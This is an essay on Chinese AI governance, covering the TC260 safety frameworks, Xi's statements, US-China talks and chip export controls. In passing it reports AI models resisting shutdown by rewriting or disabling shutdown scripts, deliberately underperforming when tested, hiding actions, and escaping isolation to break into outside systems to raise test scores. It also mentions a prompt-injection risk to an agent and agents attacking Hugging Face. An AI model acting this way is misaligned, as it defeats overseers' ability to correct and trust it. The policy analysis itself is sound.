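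The first of the four "observations" Xi presented in Shanghai was about openness and innovation, and the second was about human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support* (2026) reported that he compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider to control its direction. The comparison suits a government that wants both speed and control, since a rider wants the horse to run. Xi can also hold "always under human control" as a goal without saying how likely he thinks failure is.

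TC260 was far more concrete in Framework 3.0. Citing industry reports, it describes models that kept running after being ordered to shut down, some by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Others escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating self-improvement, and that people should watch whether it outruns their ability to foresee and control it.

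Officials could quote the same sentence from the framework's principles to justify either approving a project or stopping it. In that sentence, the framework promises equal weight to development and security, then calls AI innovation the "first priority", and then makes preventing risk its "starting point" and ultimate aim. Only much later does it propose studying common guidelines for "catastrophic risks".

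It has become harder for the government to dismiss all this as the opinion of technical experts. The committee worked under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The next day, when reporters asked the foreign ministry about American warnings, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited the new framework. He also called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and insisted that Beijing puts equal emphasis on development and security, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported.

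The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is less precise than its English translation suggests. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes between a system no longer following its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage the system. A chatbot that insults a customer would fit the first sense without threatening anyone's life. Framework 2.0 even applies the term to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, out of concern that terrorists might obtain it. Li Qiang could have meant any of these when he warned of "losing control of technology", whereas the shutdown examples in Framework 3.0 are hard to misread.

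### Which duties follow

Neither framework is binding on companies. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Some of these companies must pass a security assessment and register before launch. They must also follow rules on training data, content, user protection and labels for AI-generated material, and regulators can inspect their data and algorithms.

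A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own use therefore largely escapes these rules. This gap is serious if the danger is loss of control, because a model can break out before release, as Framework 3.0's example from testing shows. TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, but according to Zhao, outside evaluators have no legal right to continuing access at that stage.

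Guidance can become binding, though. TC260 published its first framework in September 2024 and drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months later. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks, according to Sheehan and Singer. The labelling standards came early because the Party already cared a great deal about content, so we can't infer from their speed how fast a standard on shutdown would follow.

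The committee's work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, suggests what might come first. In a separate report, it proposed eight standards on topics such as security testing and how agents work together. The report concentrates on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. It also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These measures are modest, but they would also help against a more dangerous system.

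### What going further would cost at home

If Xi said that AI might cause a catastrophe and that preventing one mattered more than meeting the AI Plus targets, investors and managers would notice at once. China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, and the state has put money into chips, models and consumer products, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). State banks and local governments follow the top leadership's priorities when they decide what to finance. A hospital director planning to buy an AI system might wait to see what the new priority meant.

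Nobody has measured this effect. Milder warnings don't seem to have stopped the boom in China, where officials said daily AI use, measured in tokens, had grown more than a thousandfold in two years. But those warnings came with encouragement to keep adopting AI, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if the government changed its priorities.

China has some recent experience of alarming the public about AI. In March 2026 the national computer emergency team warned about OpenClaw, a popular agent for automating work on a computer. It said, for instance, that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, and that the title soon passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

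Officials are willing to frighten people about AI when they see a reason to, and their warnings spread quickly. But in the OpenClaw warnings, they told users what to watch out for. An ordinary person can't do much about a frontier model escaping from a laboratory, and a warning that offers no remedy invites people to ask why the government allows companies to build such models.

If Beijing made AI catastrophe a political priority, as it did Covid-19, local officials might react more strongly than it intended. Their superiors reward them for growth but can end their careers over a disaster. During the pandemic, many of them feared punishment for an outbreak and imposed stricter lockdowns than the central government had asked for. With AI, a cautious mayor might block harmless projects. TC260 seems to want the opposite, since it recommends regulatory sandboxes in which companies can try out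 new uses under supervision, with room for mistakes. The sandboxes include conditions for exempting participants from liability, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*.

Many Chinese developers also publish open-weight models, which they can't recall or switch off once people have downloaded them. Framework 3.0 concedes that users can strip out an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy. A circuit breaker is of little use for such models. If Beijing took loss of control seriously enough to require one for the most capable models, it would have to restrict the open releases that Xi praised in the first of his four observations.

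Finally, the Party would have to admit that it might not be able to control something it has promoted for years. That admission would be awkward because the Party bases much of its claim to rule on competence. Sheehan and Singer count losing control of AI among the Party's fears, since an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do.

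The political difficulty of acknowledging catastrophic risk depends on the wording. The Party can present loss of control as a reason for stronger leadership, much as it does with floods and epidemics. It can also point to foreign failures, as a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration did in 2026 when he illustrated his warning of "extreme loss of control" with breakouts by American models. It would be harder for the Party to say that Chinese models might do the same.

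### How far off Beijing thinks the danger is

These costs explain why officials might keep quiet about a danger they believed in. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) offers another explanation, that they don't expect the worst dangers soon. Like their American rivals, Chinese companies are trying to get AI to build better AI. But they have less computing power and make slower progress, so they believe runaway improvement is still a long way off. Chan thinks policymakers "seem to share that outlook" and therefore concentrate on supply chains and on getting businesses to use AI.

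In his account, Chinese officials worry more about political and social stability. They don't want chatbots to say the wrong thing about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square protests, to harm children or to make users emotionally dependent. Above all, they don't want AI to help start a mass movement that could topple the Party. Most existing rules serve these purposes. For example, they require registration and testing before release, require labels on AI-generated content and limit humanlike chatbots.

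CAICT, a think tank inside the Chinese system, came to much the same ranking in a November 2025 report that sorted AI risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely soon. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in some industries higher, at medium priority, according to Concordia AI.

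CAICT's method can underrate rare disasters. If officials multiplied severity by likelihood, even a small chance of a catastrophe could outrank a near-certain data leak. CAICT seems to have noticed the problem, since it also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It published the ranking eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Chan sees limited signs of change. Chinese state media covered the Hugging Face attack widely. The head of China's main security agency, citing recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, issued a rare warning that AI had left critical infrastructure open to attack. Chan also reports that Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July. After Xi repeated his call for human control of AI while in Washington, an American official told the Los Angeles Times that it reflected growing concern within China.

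Framework 3.0 makes it harder to defend an official position that the danger is distant. It describes accelerating self-improvement as something AI already shows. One can believe this and still expect loss of control to be decades away, since a process can speed up for a long time before anyone loses control of it. But officials who postpone preparations because they consider the danger distant now do so despite a government-backed call for vigilance.

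A country can put development first without developing as fast as possible. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, sees the AI race as a decade-long contest in which whoever supplies the developing world with AI and makes the best use of it in industry will do well. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, she argues that this helps explain China's tighter regulation and its willingness to slow the release of models. If she is right, Beijing would accept a delay of a few months for safety more easily than Washington, where many officials think every month counts.

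### The Chinese case for taking catastrophe seriously

Some of the strongest pressure to change priorities comes from inside China. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He cites scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and wants a law that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to Concordia AI, he also admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law at all.

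Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-led a group of about 40 Chinese and foreign experts who proposed a system centred on the United Nations in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The paper openly discusses risks to human survival, and the proposed system includes emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models. The Cyberspace Administration organises the conference, so its officials have had a chance to hear the argument. But according to Concordia AI's newsletter, official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions that November barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety altogether.

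Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, warned of an AI "Chernobyl accident". In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, he argues that researchers have treated AI as an ordinary social risk and neglected its long-term consequences. He recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and backup systems. The comparison is bold at a Party school, since many people, including Mikhail Gorbachev, thought Chernobyl helped bring down the Soviet Union. It suggests that a catastrophe could damage a ruling party far more than admitting the danger early would.

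Others are closer to the regulator. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that Framework 2.0 protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, thought the same framework had brought existential risks into policy. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that at the 2025 World AI Conference, China's AI safety association held the event's first plenary on safety, where the head of a major state-linked think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

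Several prominent scientists also take part in international work. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, sits on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on research priorities for AI safety. So do Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They serve in a personal capacity, so their membership doesn't commit Beijing to anything.

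It's hard to know how much these people influence policy. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that the intense academic debate seemed to have limited effect on policymaking. TC260 has since written about catastrophic risk and models that resist shutdown, which looks like progress for the experts, but the attacks by American agents may have persuaded the committee more than any essay did. Zhou's approach may also appeal to officials because he doesn't ask them to abandon their doctrine. He wants his law to promote development as well as prevent risk, and he argues that regulating early would give China more say over global rules.

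### What research papers and safety tests can tell us

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month from Chinese researchers on frontier AI safety over the preceding half-year. Monthly output rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety evaluation results alongside any model they released over the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*.

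The growth in papers shows that more Chinese researchers find the subject worth their time and their institutions let them pursue it. Since the state funds many of those institutions, it at least tolerates the work. But AI research of all kinds is expanding, and researchers may choose a topic because it is popular at foreign journals and conferences. A government can also fund research on a danger because it is unsure whether the danger is real.

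The figure on developers only shows which companies disclosed test results. A company counts if it published results with at least one release, so the five that did may have released other models without any. The other five may have run tests and kept the results private, or given them to a regulator. Published tests may also have little to do with catastrophe. CAICT found that Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions.

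CAICT's own tests also show that official attention has gone more to cyber misuse than to loss of control. CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and rated two high-risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The same report contains no comparably substantial work on loss of control. Concordia AI, which runs its own tests, published a report in May 2026 under a headline saying that safeguards against misuse were improving while "Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates", as its *AI Safety in China* archive shows.

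None of these figures shows what Xi or his ministers privately believe. The disclosure figure shows that Beijing has not made every leading developer publish safety results, although it requires companies to register public chatbots and label AI-generated content. A rule requiring developers to test their strongest models for resistance to shutdown, including models they never release, would be much better evidence that the government now considers loss of control a priority.

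## The Chinese fear that admitting the risk would invite pressure over chips and capabilities

Chinese officials and commentators also suspect that if Beijing agreed that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, Washington would use the admission to keep China behind.

Since 2022 the United States has cited national security when restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese writers call such measures "containment", meaning an effort to hold back China's rise. If Chinese leaders said that the most capable models could kill large numbers of people, American officials could ask why anyone should sell China the chips to build them. Talks about the danger might also push Chinese officials to reveal what their models can do and where the country's defences are weak. If the talks led both countries to slow down, the United States would still be ahead.

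This argument for silence holds only if admitting the risk would change what Washington does. If American officials would restrict chips whatever Beijing said, keeping quiet does very little to protect China.

### What happened in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised their governments' first official talks on AI risk when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended later told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans brought a large team and high hopes, and raised the danger of runaway AI. They said the Chinese delegates dismissed this as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another American attempt to hold China back.

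The two governments' readouts were more polite but showed the same gap. In its readout, the United States said it had also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said in its own that it had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry, and it called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, later told the newspaper that the Chinese "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Another reason, he said, was that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence was coming, so talk of misalignment and loss of control seemed abstract to them and had little to do with how China was using AI.

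A government may believe in the danger but hide that belief because it fears a trap, or it may find the danger abstract and have nothing to hide. The Chinese delegates' behavior in Geneva fits either explanation, and some of them may have felt both ways.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested as it seemed. He says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China trails because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal. Remler is the only participant the newspaper names, so its account of why the Chinese behaved as they did is largely American.

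Sullivan had given Beijing grounds for suspicion. In September 2022, three weeks before the first sweeping chip controls, he said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. When the administration later proposed discussing the dangers of AI, Chinese diplomats could easily connect the proposal to that goal.

Americans also worry about a Chinese trap. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by pleading that it is behind, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls a 2015 promise by both governments not to support commercial cyber theft "short-lived and unenforceable". He thinks both sides may have reasons to want talks that achieve nothing.

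Biden and Xi reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons in Peru in November 2024, possibly because it did not require China to reveal anything about its models and did not affect its access to chips.

### Who voices the suspicion

By September 2026 the two governments were preparing to talk again, and Chinese media repeated the complaint from Geneva. The Korea Times reported that Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, wrote that "certain forces in Washington" were using AI risk as a pretext for tighter chip controls.

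Neither of them speaks for the government. Beijing can let them test an argument and disown it later, so their articles are evidence of what officials allow and perhaps of what some officials think. The table lists them separately from people who hold office.

| Speaker in 2026 | Official position? | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, July | Yes, as China's leader | AI must stay under human control, but countries should not overstretch the concept of national security |
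| Foreign Ministry, September | Yes | Fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance |
| Commerce Ministry, September | Yes | The United States wants a monopoly of the AI industry |
| Chen Yixin, minister of state security, September | A minister, in a signed essay | "Certain nations" use their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere |
| Xie Feng, ambassador to Washington, September | Yes | The United States should not draw an "iron curtain" around AI |
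| Yuyuantantian, September | No | Safety talks could be another form of containment |
| Global Times, September | No | Americans use AI risk as a pretext for chip controls |

Officials said much of what the media said, but in milder terms. They objected to confrontation and restrictions, but did not say in these statements that admitting a risk would lead to new controls. Xi came closest in his July speech, in which he both called for human control of AI and complained about the misuse of security claims.

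The Global Times article also accepted that the risks are real. It cited a poll at a Yale event where 93% of attendees, mainly chief executives, said so, and concluded that AI risks "are no hoax". The newspaper objected instead to what Washington might do in the name of those risks.

Some Chinese scepticism about AI risk has causes other than fear of containment. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China see AI doomsday warnings as remote and Western. These people also expect their government to be able to shut down a rogue system, impose an internet blackout and arrest whoever was responsible.

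### The reaction to Amodei

Amodei's September essay seemed to confirm Chinese suspicions by proposing a slower pace of AI development alongside continued chip controls on China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. The Foreign Ministry made its remark about fearmongering when asked about this essay, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In an editorial, Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. China Daily, another state newspaper, instead called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

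Chinese academics have read him in a similar way. In Fudan University's summary of his policy proposals, the same coalition of the United States and its allies would coordinate on AI risk, share supplies and tighten chip controls to secure a democratic lead.

If Washington wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in The Korea Times, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Chinese readers could find both parts of the alleged trap, the call for cooperation and the support for restrictions, in Amodei's essay.

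Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. Chen Yixin's essay shows how an official can acknowledge the risk without blaming China's progress. He warned of cyberattacks, deepfakes and espionage, and his examples of dangerous technology were American, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. Washington could hardly use this admission to pressure China, because it contains no evidence against Chinese models and treats American ones as the threat.

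If a Chinese minister said that a Chinese model had escaped from a laboratory, or could help terrorists make a pathogen, an American official could quote that in support of keeping chips from the model's developer. Fear of containment is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid such an admission than to avoid saying generally that AI is dangerous.

### Whether Washington waited for an admission

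Four American decisions on chips allow a rough test of this fear. For each, the table gives Washington's stated reason and what Beijing had already said or agreed to about AI risk.

| When | What Washington did | Reason it gave | What Beijing had said or done |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Chinese military systems, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses | Published general principles that AI should stay under human control |
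| January 2026 | Opened the way to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Sales to approved customers would strengthen national security | Published Framework 2.0, which discussed loss of control, four months earlier |
| 31 May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need licences too | Clarifying a requirement from 2023 | Agreed that month to new talks on AI safety |
| 16 November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres | Companies were getting around existing controls | Published Framework 3.0, which described models resisting shutdown, two months earlier |

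None of these reasons involves a Chinese statement about AI risk. The most sweeping measure came when Beijing had said least about the risk, and the only decision that loosened the controls came a few months after China published Framework 2.0. The loosening was probably due to trade bargaining and Nvidia's wish to sell chips rather than to China's candour. But if admitting the risk invited restrictions, we would expect some sign of it by now.

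The 2022 controls support part of the Chinese case, because worry about AI risk helped produce them, although the worry was American. According to the Cairo Review, American concern about the misuse of AI in general turned into concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. Policymakers feared that China would misuse AI and that it would reach artificial general intelligence first, and they adopted controls meant to slow it down.

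The same is true of later measures. In its last major chip rule, in January 2025, the Biden administration warned that advanced models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The reported export restrictions on Mythos in 2026 followed American alarm about the model. Chinese spokesmen may object so strongly to American warnings, even though their own government publishes similar ones, because they fear that American warnings are more likely to lead to new controls.

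#### The H200 licences

Before January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse licences to sell chips like the H200 to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Chips bound for China would first go to the United States for laboratory tests and presumably incur a 25% tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

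The easing is hard to reconcile with the view that Washington simply wants to deny China computing power. Beijing could answer that it left out the most powerful American chips, so China could buy more computing power and still stay behind. Amodei thought the easing went too far, and compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

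#### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. A company in Shanghai might train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. The bureau had advised that selling computing time fell outside the export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

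The rule of 16 November 2026 closed much of this route. Suppliers now need a licence for chips they know are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule can also cover chips already installed in a data centre if it starts renting them to Chinese customers. Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence as well.

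Beijing responded the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and said it broke understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both ministries complained, much as Xi had in July, that Washington had stretched the concept of national security.

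People in both countries saw the rule as a product of American politics. VOA reported that Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed it to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. WilmerHale's lawyers saw signs of a split within the administration, because the Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles", though he still called the rule containment. But if quarrels in Washington drive containment, Beijing can't do much to prevent it by being careful about what it says about AI.

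The rule also did not stop Xi from mentioning the danger. On 19 November, the day it took effect, he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should jointly guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times (2026).

Beijing has not made a more damaging admission, so any account of how Americans would use one is a guess. American officials need other governments to enforce the new rule, and a Chinese statement that Chinese models are dangerous might help them persuade Malaysia or Brazil. Members of Congress might also quote it. Chinese officials can reasonably worry about this.

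### What talks would reveal

Some American arguments for dialogue give China reason to fear exposure. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials recommend safety talks because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The officials presumably meant to persuade sceptics at home, but a Chinese security official could cite the same argument as a reason to stay away. Kimmel also thinks Beijing hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control depends on.

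China would give away little by discussing its open-weight models, which include many of its leading ones, because Americans can already test them without asking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. But talks could also touch on real secrets, such as models that companies keep private, how many chips they have, or weaknesses in Chinese power grids and banks.

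Publicly acknowledging the risk reveals much less than holding talks about it. Framework 3.0 relied on industry reports, so it didn't have to disclose any Chinese lab's results. Schaefer expects Beijing to be secretive when it matters most. She thinks it would probably withhold information after a serious AI incident, as it did with Covid-19.

#### The quarrel over distillation

American accusations of copying give Beijing another reason to be careful about how it describes its models. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the office did not accuse Beijing in its memo of endorsing these campaigns, but said that the copiers deliberately stripped out security measures. In their September advisory, American security agencies called the copying "aggressive, malicious".

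China's Commerce Ministry called the September claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. Developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but that doesn't show whether Chinese companies had permission to copy American ones. According to Trivium, Chinese officials now also argue that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trading practice.

The dispute ties safety to an accusation of theft. If a Chinese official said that a domestic model had alarming cyber skills, Americans could ask whether its developer had copied them and removed the safeguards in the process. Talks about the origin of a dangerous ability would raise the same question. However, American officials have made the accusation even without a Chinese admission.

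### Whether a slowdown would freeze the American lead

If both countries slowed down equally, China would take longer to catch up. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated. If both countries halved their pace, China would need fourteen months to reach the level American models have today, and American models would still be ahead by the same amount of progress as now.

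A freeze would hurt China only if China would otherwise have closed the gap. Feith, in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main chip designer, and that the gap could grow to seventeen times by 2027. Remler says that leaders of some Chinese laboratories think they may never catch up. If they are right, a freeze would suit Beijing better than the present trend, since it would stop the gap from growing. Beijing has good reason to refuse one if Chinese engineers expect to overtake the Americans soon.

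The effect on China would also depend on what slowed down. A limit on training new models would not stop Huawei from improving its chips, so China could use the time to reduce its main weakness. A limit combined with tighter chip controls, as Amodei wants, would remove much of that benefit.

Kimmel compares China's position on AI to its nuclear policy. Beijing seems to be building towards nuclear parity with the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and he thinks it may treat AI the same way. This explains why Chinese leaders might refuse a treaty that limits training better than it explains why they would avoid admitting a danger. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, even called for the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

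### The American answer

American officials say the chip controls are aimed at China's military and security services, so Beijing's views on AI risk have nothing to do with them. The rules partly support this. According to the law firm Fenwick, companies that want to sell H200 chips to China must rule out military and intelligence customers, as well as any use in work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. They must also check that buyers won't pass trained models on to undisclosed users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing controls.

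The military concern is also understandable. The chips that train a chatbot can help design weapons or analyse surveillance footage, and the Chinese government has long encouraged its armed forces to use civilian technology. An American official could support the controls without ever having thought about runaway AI.

But many Americans defend the same rules as a way to win the race. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it would strengthen security and protect America's lead in superintelligence, VOA reported. Feith credits export controls with helping to push China's chips further behind. Because supporters cite both security and competition, Beijing understandably believes the rules are meant to keep China behind.

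Washington can be sincere about both its security and its competitive reasons for pressing China over chips. Which reason is stronger hardly matters to China's decision about what to admit, because neither depends on Beijing admitting the risk. A military planner in Washington will worry about Chinese chips even if Chinese officials insist that AI is harmless.

The American answer leaves out how the controls affect trust. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance of 31 May as a clarification of old rules. But it came in the same month as Trump's visit to Beijing, and China saw it differently. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls under a security pretext. Kimmel advises leaving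 export controls to the economic talks that already cover them, so that diplomats can discuss AI safety separately. That might keep a meeting from going the way the Geneva talks did, but the controls would remain in place.

### Beijing's preferred forum

As an alternative to admitting the risk on American terms, China's leaders want the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI and are promoting a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Global Times describes it as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI's opportunities and challenges, while The Korea Times still called it a proposal in September 2026.

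Beijing has less to lose by acknowledging catastrophic AI risk at the UN than in talks with Washington alone. In bilateral talks, Chinese diplomats face a rival that controls the chips and wants to discuss Chinese capabilities. Many of the other countries at the UN are poorer, want access to AI, and have no frontier models of their own. There, China can call loss of control a danger to all humanity and oppose restrictions on technology in the same text. Khaama Press' *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance* reports that Guo warned against exclusive blocs, which he said would hold back innovation in developing countries.

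The UN is also unlikely to demand much. Its General Assembly can recommend rules but can't send inspectors into a laboratory in Hangzhou, and China has a veto in the Security Council. In an organisation based in Shanghai, Chinese officials would strongly influence the agenda and could present China as helping to write the rules rather than being their target.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to establish centralised control of AI. Beijing can therefore call for global governance with little risk of having to submit to it soon. Its calls may still be sincere, since a government that fears American rules would prefer rules it helps to write.

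Working through the UN doesn't protect China completely. Members of Congress can quote a sentence from a UN document as easily as one from a summit, and American officials could still ignore the accompanying paragraph about open access. The UN would also struggle to handle an AI incident that unfolds within hours and involves companies in only two countries.

Beijing hasn't made the UN a condition for talking to Washington. After the September summit, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for AI governance and said in the same answer that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Yuyuantantian had warned that month that safety talks might be containment. With American chip controls still in place, it then wrote that both countries had a responsibility to manage AI, including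 the risks of misuse and loss of control, according to The Business Times' *China media says US shares responsibility for managing AI*.

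## How the costs change when both governments speak together

American and Chinese officials who worry about admitting that AI could cause a catastrophe usually imagine their own government speaking alone while the other takes advantage. If Trump and Xi made the same admission together, neither could exploit it so easily. But each would have to defend at home his decision to sign a statement with his country's main rival, a political problem he would avoid by speaking alone.

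### What each capital would pay

| Cost | Washington alone | Washington jointly | Beijing alone | Beijing jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure for caution and rules at home | Moderate | The same or slightly higher | Moderate, since it would disturb growth plans | Slightly lower if the Americans slow down too |
| Handicap in the race | Only if the words slow American work | Small if both act, full if only Washington does | Only if the words slow Chinese work | Small if both act, full if only Beijing does |
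| Pressure over chips and capabilities | None | Beijing may ask for looser controls | Small for general statements, larger for admissions about Chinese models | Smaller, because Washington admits the same danger |
| Looking soft on the rival | None | New | None | New, but equal standing with Washington brings prestige |
| Accepting limits from outside | None | New, even if the text sets no limits | None | New, given the suspicion of containment |
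| Depending on a partner who may not act | None | New | None | New, since American policy can change with each president |

A joint statement would not remove the pressure for domestic rules in Washington. A senator who wants a frontier AI law can quote the president's words whether or not Xi agreed to them. The pressure might even grow, because opponents of regulation often argue that China won't hold back, which would be harder to argue once Xi had signed the same warning. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump himself moved from talking about shared danger to talking about shared rules. "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes," he told Fox News, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) in The Epoch Times. He named no particular rule and ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

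For Beijing, the equivalent drawback is disruption to its plans for spreading AI through the economy. If American companies slowed down as well, China would have less reason to fear falling behind, and a ministry that wanted more safety testing could argue for it more easily.

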